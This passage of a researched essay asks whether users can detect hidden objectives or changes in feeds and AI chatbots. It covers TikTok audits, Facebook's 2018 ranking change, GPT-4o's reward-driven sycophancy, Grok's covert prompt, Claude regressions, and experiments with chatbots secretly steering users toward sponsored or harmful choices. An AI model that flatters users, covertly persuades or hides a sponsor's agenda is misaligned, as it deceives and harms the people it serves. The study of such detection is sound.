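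The study is evidence against the belief that a like immediately and visibly changes the feed. To find out whether likes have any effect at all, researchers need to compare the feed after a like with what the same feed would have shown without it.

In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok's feed responds when users signal that they don't want to see a topic. They gave automated accounts identical histories and then had them behave differently. The feed responded both to explicit signals, such as pressing "Not Interested", and to implicit ones. "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but users have to press and hold a video to find it. Once the accounts stopped signaling, many of their feeds filled with the unwanted topic again. Northeastern Global News reports that this could begin within minutes.

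A user who believes that the button works is therefore right as long as they keep pressing it. Someone who wants to stop seeing videos about sports betting, one of the topics in the study, may press it a few times, see fewer of them and conclude that TikTok has registered their preference. If the videos return, the user may decide that TikTok wants them to gamble. But the return of the videos would also fit a system that gives little weight to old signals, or one that tries topics again in case the user's interests have changed.

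Users have better evidence when they say that TikTok gradually gets to know them. In the histories that Masood and colleagues collected, the average number of likes on recommended videos fell by about 617 per day, which the researchers interpret as a shift from general hits to videos that suit the particular user. However, users can easily misjudge how narrow their feed is. On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on just five of 100 topics, but roughly four of those five were different the next day. Someone who judges by a single evening might wrongly conclude that TikTok's algorithm classifies them as interested only in cooking.

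A belief that passes a test may later become false. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, an article by the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes an attempt to repeat earlier studies of what shapes the feed. The earlier studies found that following creators had the strongest influence, but the repeat found that watching videos for longer did. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), the paper behind the article, concludes that the findings of one-off audits often hold only for a short time. A user who had correctly worked out that following creators was the best way to steer the feed could therefore have been wrong later without making any mistake in reasoning.

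### Where the beliefs come from

Some users infer how a feed works from its behavior. One of Felaco's participants, who had told TikTok he was interested in sports, noticed that he got more soccer when he scrolled quickly past other sports and watched soccer. This was a small, fairly good experiment. A YouTube user in Ghori and colleagues' study was less systematic. They deleted their search history, unsubscribed from channels and removed videos from their "watch later" list, and estimated that this removed about half the unwanted recommendations. They credited the last two steps, but couldn't be sure which had helped because they had changed several things together.

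Other beliefs come from the interface. Some of Ghori and colleagues' participants thought the system compares them with similar users because of on-screen notes, such as one saying that people who bought one item had also bought another. In Alvarado and colleagues' interviews, several participants agreed that subscriptions and comments affect recommendations, but only after the interviewer suggested it, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they had worked out before the interview.

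Users also learn about algorithms from the media and from conversations with peers, according to research cited by Felaco. One of the Italian participants had read on a blog how to reset the feed. Others believed that people listen to their conversations through the phone's microphone and use what they hear to choose ads and videos. Felaco points out that coverage of privacy scandals helps shape this belief.

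Coincidence can sustain such a belief. Masood and colleagues note that their participants typically viewed about 300 videos a day. Someone who sees 300 videos and talks about 20 subjects in a day will probably notice an occasional match, and is more likely to remember it than the videos that didn't match. A system that predicts what someone will want from what similar people watched can also produce eerie matches without listening to conversations.

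Schools don't seem to teach young people much about social media algorithms. Almost 40% of the young Americans in Chung's 2025 survey said they had received little or no education about them in middle and high school.

Platforms explain their recommendations, but these explanations aren't always true. TikTok lets users see an explanation for why it recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked these explanations using automated accounts whose every action they knew. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it received.

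The 34% covers one false reason given to one account, so it isn't an overall error rate. But Mousavi and colleagues found many other explanations that didn't fit what the accounts had done. The explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. These may well be true, but they don't explain why TikTok chose this video over thousands of others that are also popular there.

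Users can catch a false explanation of a recommendation only by remembering what they did. If the explanation wrongly cites their comments, someone who has never commented will notice the error, but someone who comments now and then will probably accept it, and may start commenting more carefully to improve their feed. That user now has a false belief about the system's inputs, and has good reason to trust the explanation because it comes from the company that runs the system.

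Even accurate explanations of this kind would reveal little about the objective. "You commented on similar videos" identifies the information the system used, but not the objective it was optimizing. TikTok describes its goal separately and in general terms, as serving "a range of relevant and entertaining content", in an announcement quoted by Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*. A feed that maximized viewing time could come with the same explanations and stated goal.

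*To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), a study of recommendations on social media, found that most users had not yet seen an explanation for a recommendation. They expected explanations to improve their experience and wanted them to be short and free of technical language.

Users' beliefs come from many sources, so a correct belief is poor evidence that someone inferred it from the system's outputs. Widespread agreement among users proves little for the same reason. If 30 people say that a feed promotes engagement after reading the same article, their answers together count as one piece of evidence.

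### What researchers can't check while formulas are secret

Alvarado and colleagues chose not to assess whether their participants understood YouTube accurately, because YouTube has not published a model of its system to compare with their beliefs. Nearly all the interview studies have this problem. Researchers can report that people believe a feed favors sponsors or tries to keep them watching, and how those beliefs affect behavior, but not what share of the beliefs are correct. The tests by Klug, Masood, Kaplan and their colleagues avoid this problem by examining how the feed behaves. They show which actions and features go along with which recommendations, so they mostly check beliefs about inputs.

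A leak can sometimes help check what users believe. The leaked TikTok formula that Milli and colleagues describe counts expected playing time, which supports the participant in Felaco's study who thought that TikTok recommends similar videos to keep users engaged. But the formula may have changed since the leak, and one match doesn't show how many users would give the right answer or how they reached it.

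X's published ranking code is a better standard for judging users' beliefs, but no study appears to have compared what X's users say their feed promotes with that code. Popowski and colleagues made this kind of comparison using their own rules.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask users what they think the feed promotes before showing them any options, since a list would give away some of the answers. They could then ask specific questions, such as whether a predicted reply counts for more than a predicted like. They would have to record the date of each answer, because X changes its weights. They would also have to ask users how they learned about the feed, because someone who read about the weights in the news may answer every question correctly and still be unable to infer the weights of a platform that keeps them secret.

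## When users noticed that a deployed system had changed

Users' beliefs are sometimes easier to check after a system suddenly changes, because documents leak, the company explains itself, or outsiders happen to be collecting data already. A sudden change also makes the users' task easier, because they can notice that today's outputs differ from last week's without having to work out what the system promotes in general.

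Noticing a change is not enough to detect a hidden objective, because a bug can make a system worse without changing its objective. Users can therefore be right that the behavior changed but wrong about the cause.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced a new way of ranking its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the aim was to make the feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

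Publishers and political parties saw something else. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes an email that Jonah Peretti, head of BuzzFeed, sent Facebook that fall. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti concluded that the new ranking rewarded divisiveness. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

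Brad Parscale, the digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, thought "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos.

The documents largely support Peretti. Facebook measured its success with a point system in which a significant comment counted for 30 times as much as a like, with multipliers for who was interacting. If all 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's post counted as significant, they equaled 480,000 likes before the multipliers. Facebook's own data scientists cited Peretti's complaint in a memo warning of "unhealthy side effects". The documents also show that Facebook had a less publicized motive, which was that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that the company quickly came up with the new metric that December. Hagey and Horwitz quote neither Peretti nor Parscale as suspecting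 this motive.

Parscale's theory has less support. He says political videos began to decline in mid-2017, about half a year before Facebook came up with the metric, when engagement was falling across the platform. The right-wing site Breitbart did lose 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, compared with 13% for BuzzFeed, but Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost 53%. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a later study in which shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties. The researchers thought the ranking change was a possible cause but couldn't be sure. Someone at Facebook may still have wanted fewer conservative videos, but these results show little sign of it.

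The Polish complaint also needs some caution, partly because a party that attacks its opponents has an obvious reason to blame the algorithm. An independent analysis of party posts, published in a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), did find that negative messages were more likely to get many shares after 2018. But the opposition party Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and Facebook's report doesn't name the party that went to 80%.

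### Flattery from ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon complained that the model had become far too flattering and agreeable, although OpenAI's published principles discourage such sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

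The users were right about the behavior and could complain about it without a theory of its cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, training had pushed the model toward winning approval, though nobody at the company intended it. OpenAI calls the account an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it.

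The update had passed the tests OpenAI required before launch, none of which tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a small A/B test liked it. Those users were presumably much like the ones who complained a few days later. The two groups may have reacted differently because a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and a single compliment is pleasant. A user has to see several answers to notice that the model praises all of their ideas, and has to talk to a friend to learn that it praises all of the friend's ideas too.

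### Grok on South Africa

In the early hours of May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then discussed attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives another example, in which someone had asked about a player's salary.

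The natural inference was that somebody had told Grok to talk about this. Musk was an obvious suspect because, according to SpaceDaily, he had earlier accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". After more than a day of silence, xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorized and, according to Newsday (2025), blamed an employee.

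Anyone who suspected a deliberate, undisclosed instruction was therefore right, but it is less clear who wanted it there. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the people involved, so the claim that an employee acted without permission rests on the company's word.

### Claude's two bad spells

In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was giving worse answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributed the problem to three bugs and denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, as some users had presumably suspected. One bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model from August 5 and, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16% in the worst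 hour on August 31. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, could remove the most probable next word from consideration.

Users were right that quality had dropped, but their reports contradicted each other, partly because a conversation that had landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the 50,000 requests go wrong. If the bad answers are spread at random, about a third of the users get at least one, and most of them will think little of it. If all the bad answers go to the same eight users, those users find Claude unusable, while the other 992 report that it works fine.

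The explanation comes from Anthropic alone, but it is unusually detailed and includes code that reproduces the compiler fault. A bug also explains the stray Thai characters much better than a plan to save money would. But users have only Anthropic's word for its broader claim that it never lowers quality on purpose.

The complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users sharing benchmarks and side-by-side outputs to work out what had changed. Many speculated that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to cut costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. Axios also mentioned the theory that users had got used to Claude and started to notice its flaws.

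A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that the tool had got worse, for three separate reasons:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program look frozen.
- From March 26, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
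- On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words. In later tests, this cost 3% on one evaluation.

Users were right about the decline and partly right about the cause. Anthropic had deliberately cut Claude's default effort, and its own tests had shown that this made Claude slightly less intelligent. A message in the product explained the change, although most users stayed on the new default. Anthropic denies that a shortage of computing power played any part, but its denial is the only evidence against the users' theory about the motive. Less thinking also takes less computing, and *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said demand had stretched its infrastructure.

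Anthropic had also started hiding Claude's thinking on screen. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny, explained that this changed only the display. But users who suspected Claude was thinking less now couldn't see its thinking unless they changed a setting.

How much worse the tool got is uncertain. Nolan reports that the head of a cybersecurity firm measured a 47% drop in code quality. Anthropic's figure of 3% covers only the effect of a single instruction. Nolan also cites tests in which the newest Claude model introduced security flaws in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older models. Those figures compare models, so they aren't evidence that the tool got worse within a month.

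### TikTok after the takeover

On January 22, 2026, a group of mostly American investors took over TikTok's US business. The company said it hadn't changed the algorithm. Within days, creators reported that they couldn't upload videos critical of President Trump or the immigration agency ICE, or that such videos got zero views. Some users couldn't send private messages containing the word "Epstein".

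Many users concluded that TikTok's new owners were censoring political content. One of the investors is Oracle, the company of Larry Ellison, an ally of Trump. Reason (2026) reported that Scott Wiener, a California state senator, called TikTok "state-controlled media". TikTok blamed a power outage at a data center. Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) reports that, according to the company, one of the resulting bugs displayed zero views on videos that people had watched.

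Eight academics with data on public posts could compare the two explanations. If the new owners were suppressing politics, videos about recipes and the Oscars should have continued as usual. But Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) reports that posts on every topic the researchers tracked fell almost to zero on January 25, the day of the outage, and then recovered. Creators were right that something was stopping their videos, but the problem apparently wasn't specific to politics.

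The researchers couldn't rule out that TikTok had suppressed a small number of posts, or that it had hidden anti-Trump videos while pro-Trump ones filled the gap. They also couldn't see private messages. NPR's tests, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), found that TikTok blocked "Epstein" for some users but not others, and the company was still looking for the cause. One of the researchers says in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that TikTok can say "just about anything" about changes to its algorithm and nobody outside the company can verify it.

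Some users remained suspicious after the outage ended. Ryan Broderick, who edits a newsletter about internet culture, told Talking Points Memo that TikTok had since taken down several of his videos without explanation. Creators often rely on their own statistics to judge whether a platform has shadow-banned them. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how badly such statistics can mislead. In April 2026 they recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour. When they treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, the gap between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos looked overwhelming (p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷). But a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so the readings were not independent. When they compared whole accounts instead, a pro-Israel account had more views per follower than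 a pro-Palestinian one in about 53% of pairings, which is no better than chance.

They also assigned the political sides at random, so there was no real gap to find. The hourly method still reported a significant gap 95% of the time. A creator who checks a video every hour and counts each disappointing number as new proof makes the same mistake.

Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that TikTok was not suppressing either side to a moderate or large degree. That is slightly stronger than their evidence supports. With only 25 accounts on this topic, their result is still compatible with pro-Israel accounts winning 70% of the pairings. The data also begin in April, so they can't show what happened in January.

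### What makes a change noticeable

Users could tell from a single reply that Grok had changed, without remembering how it had behaved the day before, because it answered questions about baseball by discussing South African politics.

At the other extreme, ChatGPT's models gradually picked up a habit over several generations, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that they mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, though a single "little goblin" seemed harmless. The habit drew wide attention after the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people discovered that OpenAI had instructed its coding tool never to mention goblins unless they were relevant.

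This happened because OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. A user who switched between personalities might have spotted the connection, but most people saw only the occasional goblin mention after the habit had spread to the other modes.

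| Change | How it began | A typical output | Time until the company acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's instruction | Overnight | Absurd | Hours |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Over two days | Pleasant or cloying | 3 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | With 0.8% of requests | An ordinary mistake | 30 days |
| Claude Code's lower effort | At once, for users on the default | A slightly weaker answer | 34 days |
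| ChatGPT's goblins | Gradually | A harmless metaphor | Several model generations |

The last column is only a rough guide to how noticeable each change was, because it also depends on how hard the problem was to fix and how quickly the company admitted it. But the order is what we would expect if people notice sudden and bizarre changes most easily.

When a single output looks normal, users need something to compare it with. Peretti had BuzzFeed's traffic figures, and some Claude Code users had saved outputs and benchmarks. Most people have only their memory, so they can't easily tell whether a model has got worse or has just stopped impressing them.

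Comparing experiences helps users distinguish bad luck from a general change, but what they learn depends on whom they ask. A creator whose video about ICE got no views could find many others with the same problem. They would have learned more from someone who posts recipes, because that comparison would help show whether the problem also affected videos on other subjects.

### Why the motive is harder to name

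Most of these users noticed something real, but they were less reliable about the cause because the symptoms often fit several explanations equally well. Answers get worse whether a company is saving money, trying to shorten the wait, or dealing with a bug. So users relied on what they knew about the owner, such as Musk's views on South Africa, Ellison's friendship with Trump, or Anthropic's shortage of computing power. This at least pointed toward a political instruction in Grok's case, but it misled people about TikTok's outage.

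Users can get the technical details right and still be unable to settle the motive. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that switched some ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen. The Decoder reports that users identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" and that OpenAI confirmed the switching, saying it happened when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. In the OpenAI forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, one user insisted that the only reason was to save resources. Only OpenAI's word contradicts this. But the two explanations predict different behavior, since a system designed to save resources should also switch models on long, unemotional requests.

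Asking the chatbot about its own behavior is not much help. When a user asked Grok why some of its replies about South Africa were disappearing, it answered that X's moderation policies "likely play a role". During the Claude Code dispute, an analyst asked Claude, which replied that there had been real changes but the most extreme stories of secret nerfing were overstated. That summary turned out to be fair, but Claude presumably based it on the same public reports everyone else was reading.

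It also isn't always clear what it means for users to be right. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and users said it had made Claude think less. Both can be true, because Anthropic changed a setting in the product without changing the model. Whether the company "nerfed" Claude is a question about its intentions, but the setting affects the quality of users' code whatever the company intended.

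The Good Authority researchers worry that wrong accusations create a "Suspect's Dividend": a company has less reason to avoid favoring the government if people will accuse it of doing so whatever it does.

The Facebook case has the best evidence about motives, because the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed what employees had written to each other at the time. Without those documents, the public would have had little basis for choosing between Zuckerberg's account of the change and Parscale's.

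### The changes nobody noticed

These cases can't show how often users notice that a system has changed, because each became known through someone noticing. A change that nobody notices leads to no complaints and usually no postmortem.

Some changes come to light in other ways, and users may barely notice even a change to the objective itself. By October 2020, Facebook had gradually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Poland's far-right Confederation party does well with emotional posts, and it has a professional social media team and 664,000 followers. Yet a year later it hadn't noticed much of an impact, according to the Stars and Stripes article, perhaps because the effect on its posts was small.

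The cases can't provide a false-alarm rate either, because journalists don't write about the complaints that have nothing to do with a real change. Anthropic says that it initially struggled to tell the August 2025 reports from normal variation in feedback, so some people complain about quality at any time. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, and between 900 and 1,100 of them complain in a normal week. A bug that affects 0.8% of users, a tenth of whom complain, adds 80 complaints. The total may still look like a normal week, and most of the complaints have nothing to do with the bug.

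The public record consists largely of internal tests' failures, because users never see the problems those tests catch. So although internal tests missed what users later reported in the GPT-4o case and both Claude cases, this also doesn't show that users are better at noticing problems than the companies' own staff.

The known cases are probably also more conspicuous than a competent attempt to steer users would be. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla secretly instructed a chatbot to argue against users' views on one economic policy, and users rated its intent to persuade only slightly higher than an ordinary chatbot's. Every case here also involves a system that changed after people had started using it. If a shop's assistant has favored the house brand since its first day, customers have no earlier, unbiased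 version to compare it with.

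## How often people notice a hidden agenda in an AI assistant

Researchers can study assistants that have had a hidden objective from the start by building several versions of an assistant and giving only some of them the objective. They then know which users are talking to a version that has it.

Assistants with hidden agendas matter more now that chatbots carry advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google brought ads to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after gentle prompting from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey of 48 people, of whom 64.6% considered ads in a chatbot's answers unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable.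 One respondent found it "very scary" that people often miss hidden ads because they trust AI.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one from a catalog of 5,495. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly made a fifth of the books they saw "sponsored", so on average these suited them no better or worse than the others. About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

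- a search page with sponsored books at the top
- a chatbot that listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally
- a chatbot that tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored book, without disclosing this
- a chatbot that did the same, but with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand that it would promote some products
- a chatbot that tried to persuade people and to keep them from noticing

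Each chatbot offered five books at a time, one of them sponsored. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes got a list of the books they had seen and marked the ones the system seemed to favor.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Marked books that were sponsored, among those who reported bias | Detection score |
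|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

People using the search page picked a sponsored book only slightly more often than the 20% expected from random choice. People using the persuasive chatbot picked one nearly three times as often as those using the search page.

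Each person's detection score is the share of the books they marked that were really sponsored, so a person who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. A person who reported no bias scored zero. The score for a condition is the average over everyone in it, which is roughly the product of the two preceding columns. For the persuasive chatbot, this is 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179.

Most of the failures came from people who noticed no bias at all. The persuasive chatbot's users fell about 82 points short of a perfect score. People who reported no bias accounted for about 78 of those points, and people who reported bias but marked the wrong books accounted for about 4. Among all the chatbot's users, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and only 22.3% reported bias, so at least 38.9% chose a sponsored book and reported no bias. Some of them would have chosen the same book without any persuasion.

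### What the people who noticed had noticed

Users who suspected the assistant of promoting something could usually tell what it was (80.1%), but they may have become suspicious because one book's description stood out. In that case, they knew which book it was before they answered the first question. Telling the other 78% of users to be suspicious might therefore help them much less.

Marking the right book is also easier than identifying the assistant's objective. Participants chose from a list and didn't have to explain the bias. Someone who thought the chatbot was pushing bestsellers would be scored as correct if the bestseller they marked was sponsored.

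The signs of persuasion were fairly visible. On average, the persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it nearly always praised the sponsored book more. It also tended to add caveats about the other books or describe them perfunctorily. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, but the researchers didn't vary these behaviors experimentally, so they may not be the cause. Unlike users of a feed, these users could see the alternatives that the chatbot was playing down.

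An honest assistant that believed one book was right for the reader might put it first, write more about it and mention the drawbacks of the rest, just as an assistant paid to promote that book might. After a single request, the two can look much the same. Customers have the same problem when a shop recommends its house-brand kettle and that kettle is also the best reviewed.

Salvi and colleagues didn't include an honest but enthusiastic chatbot, which makes their results harder to interpret. The closest figure to a false-alarm rate is the 10.7% for their neutral chatbot, but that chatbot also put sponsored books first. The figure probably understates how often people would accuse an honest assistant that argued for its recommendations. Users of such an assistant might also report bias and mark its favorite with 80% accuracy. So the experiment shows that about a fifth of users noticed that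 the persuasive chatbot had favorites, but not that they could tell it had an ulterior motive.

### What labels and a warning changed

With labels and a warning, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the labels and warning may help somewhat. They didn't undo most of the persuasion, since only 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book with the neutral chatbot.

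The detection score of 35.1% is harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted products even though they had seen labels. But the question was about "bias". Someone who has just read that the chatbot will promote some products, and has seen which ones, may consider this advertising and answer that they noticed no bias. The researchers also suspect that participants didn't connect the labels with bias. Asking "Which books was the chatbot promoting?" would have been a better test.

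Participants' later decisions are better evidence that the labels left something out. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and that the study was about persuasion, and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen labels, but by only 1.2 points in the search group. If people had already learned everything they cared about from the labels, the explanation should have changed fewer minds. Readers can learn from a label that somebody paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot's warnings about the other four books served the same purpose.

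The same choice shows that participants had little at stake. More than 60% of people in every condition preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, although books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. People may be easier to steer, and less watchful, when they don't much care about the outcome. A customer spending $200 of their own money might read the chatbot's arguments more critically.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) summarizes another study, by Tang and colleagues, in which 179 people often failed to recognize personalized ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers that didn't disclose them. The book buyers rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot at 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral one, so their satisfaction didn't reveal the persuasion either.

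### Advisers with a hidden incentive

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers whose hidden objective was bad for the user. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical requests for advice, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every request came with four options, one good and three harmful. For example, one harmful product had a low initial price but required a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget.

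Participants rated the options before and after talking to an adviser for at least ten turns. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o. One was neutral, and one secretly favored one harmful option. A third favored the same option and also had a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Topic and adviser | Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Participants who found the adviser helpful | Participants who volunteered a suspicion |
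|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0 of 40 |
| Purchases, hidden incentive | 61.4% | 86.8% | 5 of 38 |
| Purchases, hidden incentive and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 11 of 38 |
| Emotional problems, neutral | 12.8% | 87.2% | 1 of 39 |
| Emotional problems, hidden incentive | 42.3% | 86.5% | 3 of 37 |
| Emotional problems, hidden incentive and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 4 of 41 |

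The last two columns come from open-ended answers, which the researchers sorted into categories. They never asked whether the adviser had an ulterior motive, so they could count a suspicion only if a participant mentioned it when describing their overall impression. Some participants may have had doubts but written about something else, so the counts are best read as minimums.

For purchases, significantly fewer people found the adviser with tactics helpful than the neutral one, though Sabour and colleagues describe the helpfulness figures as comparable across advisers. Some of the people who didn't find the adviser with tactics helpful may have sensed that its advice was poor without suspecting a motive. Still, nearly four in five people who dealt with this adviser called it helpful.

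The tactics did not increase the share of harmful decisions, but they may have made people more likely to suspect the adviser. In the purchase scenarios, 11 people voiced a suspicion about the adviser that used tactics, compared with 5 for the adviser without them. The groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

A bad decision is also weak evidence that the adviser had a hidden incentive. More than a quarter of purchasing decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral adviser, and such a shift was only about twice as likely when the adviser had a hidden incentive.

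### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues followed 3,160 registered voters for 12 weeks, whereas choosing a book or discussing three hypothetical problems takes an hour at most. The voters first used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them got a version that covertly argued against each voter's position on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It did so only in conversations on related subjects, such as jobs or taxes, unlike Grok, which in May 2025 brought up South Africa with people asking about baseball. The other voters kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end just over 500 of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

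The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one policy question, these effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the chatbot "felt biased" and that it was trying to persuade them. Ratings from users of the covert version were 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations (about an eighth of a point) higher than those from users of the ordinary chatbot. After the open conversation, the differences were more than ten times as large, at 1.28 and 1.55 standard deviations.

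Users of the covert version were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. Each of these differences only just reached statistical significance after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Neither trust in the chatbot nor the number of messages people sent fell. The message count is weak evidence that users were content, because the researchers paid them for every week with at least ten conversations.

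### A faint average and an individual user

A rise of an eighth of a point could mean that 13 in 100 users gave an answer one point higher than they otherwise would have, or that 3 in 100 went from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and the other 97 noticed nothing. The averages don't show whether many people had a vague impression or a few recognized what the chatbot was doing.

In either case, a single user's answer is very little to go on. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve and we pick one user of each chatbot at random, the covert chatbot would get a higher persuasiveness rating than the ordinary one only about 54% of the time. For the open conversation, the figure is about 86%.

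Suppose 150 of every 1,000 users of an ordinary chatbot think it is trying to persuade them. A shift of 0.128 standard deviations would raise this to about 182 for a version that covertly tries to persuade them. All 182 would be right, but most of them would have suspected the ordinary chatbot too. A company or researcher could detect this difference by comparing two groups, but would need about 960 people in each to have an 80% chance of doing so.

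Velez and colleagues also didn't ask people what they thought the chatbot was promoting. Someone who thought it leaned left in general would have raised the average for bias without noticing anything about basic income. These results therefore bear on whether people detect a hidden agenda, but not on whether they can identify it.

The average includes many people who had nothing to notice, because 40% of those assigned to the covert version never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. If none of them became more suspicious, suspicion rose by about 0.2 standard deviations among the rest, which is more than the average but still too small for one user's rating to be much use.

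### Why the book chatbot was so much more effective

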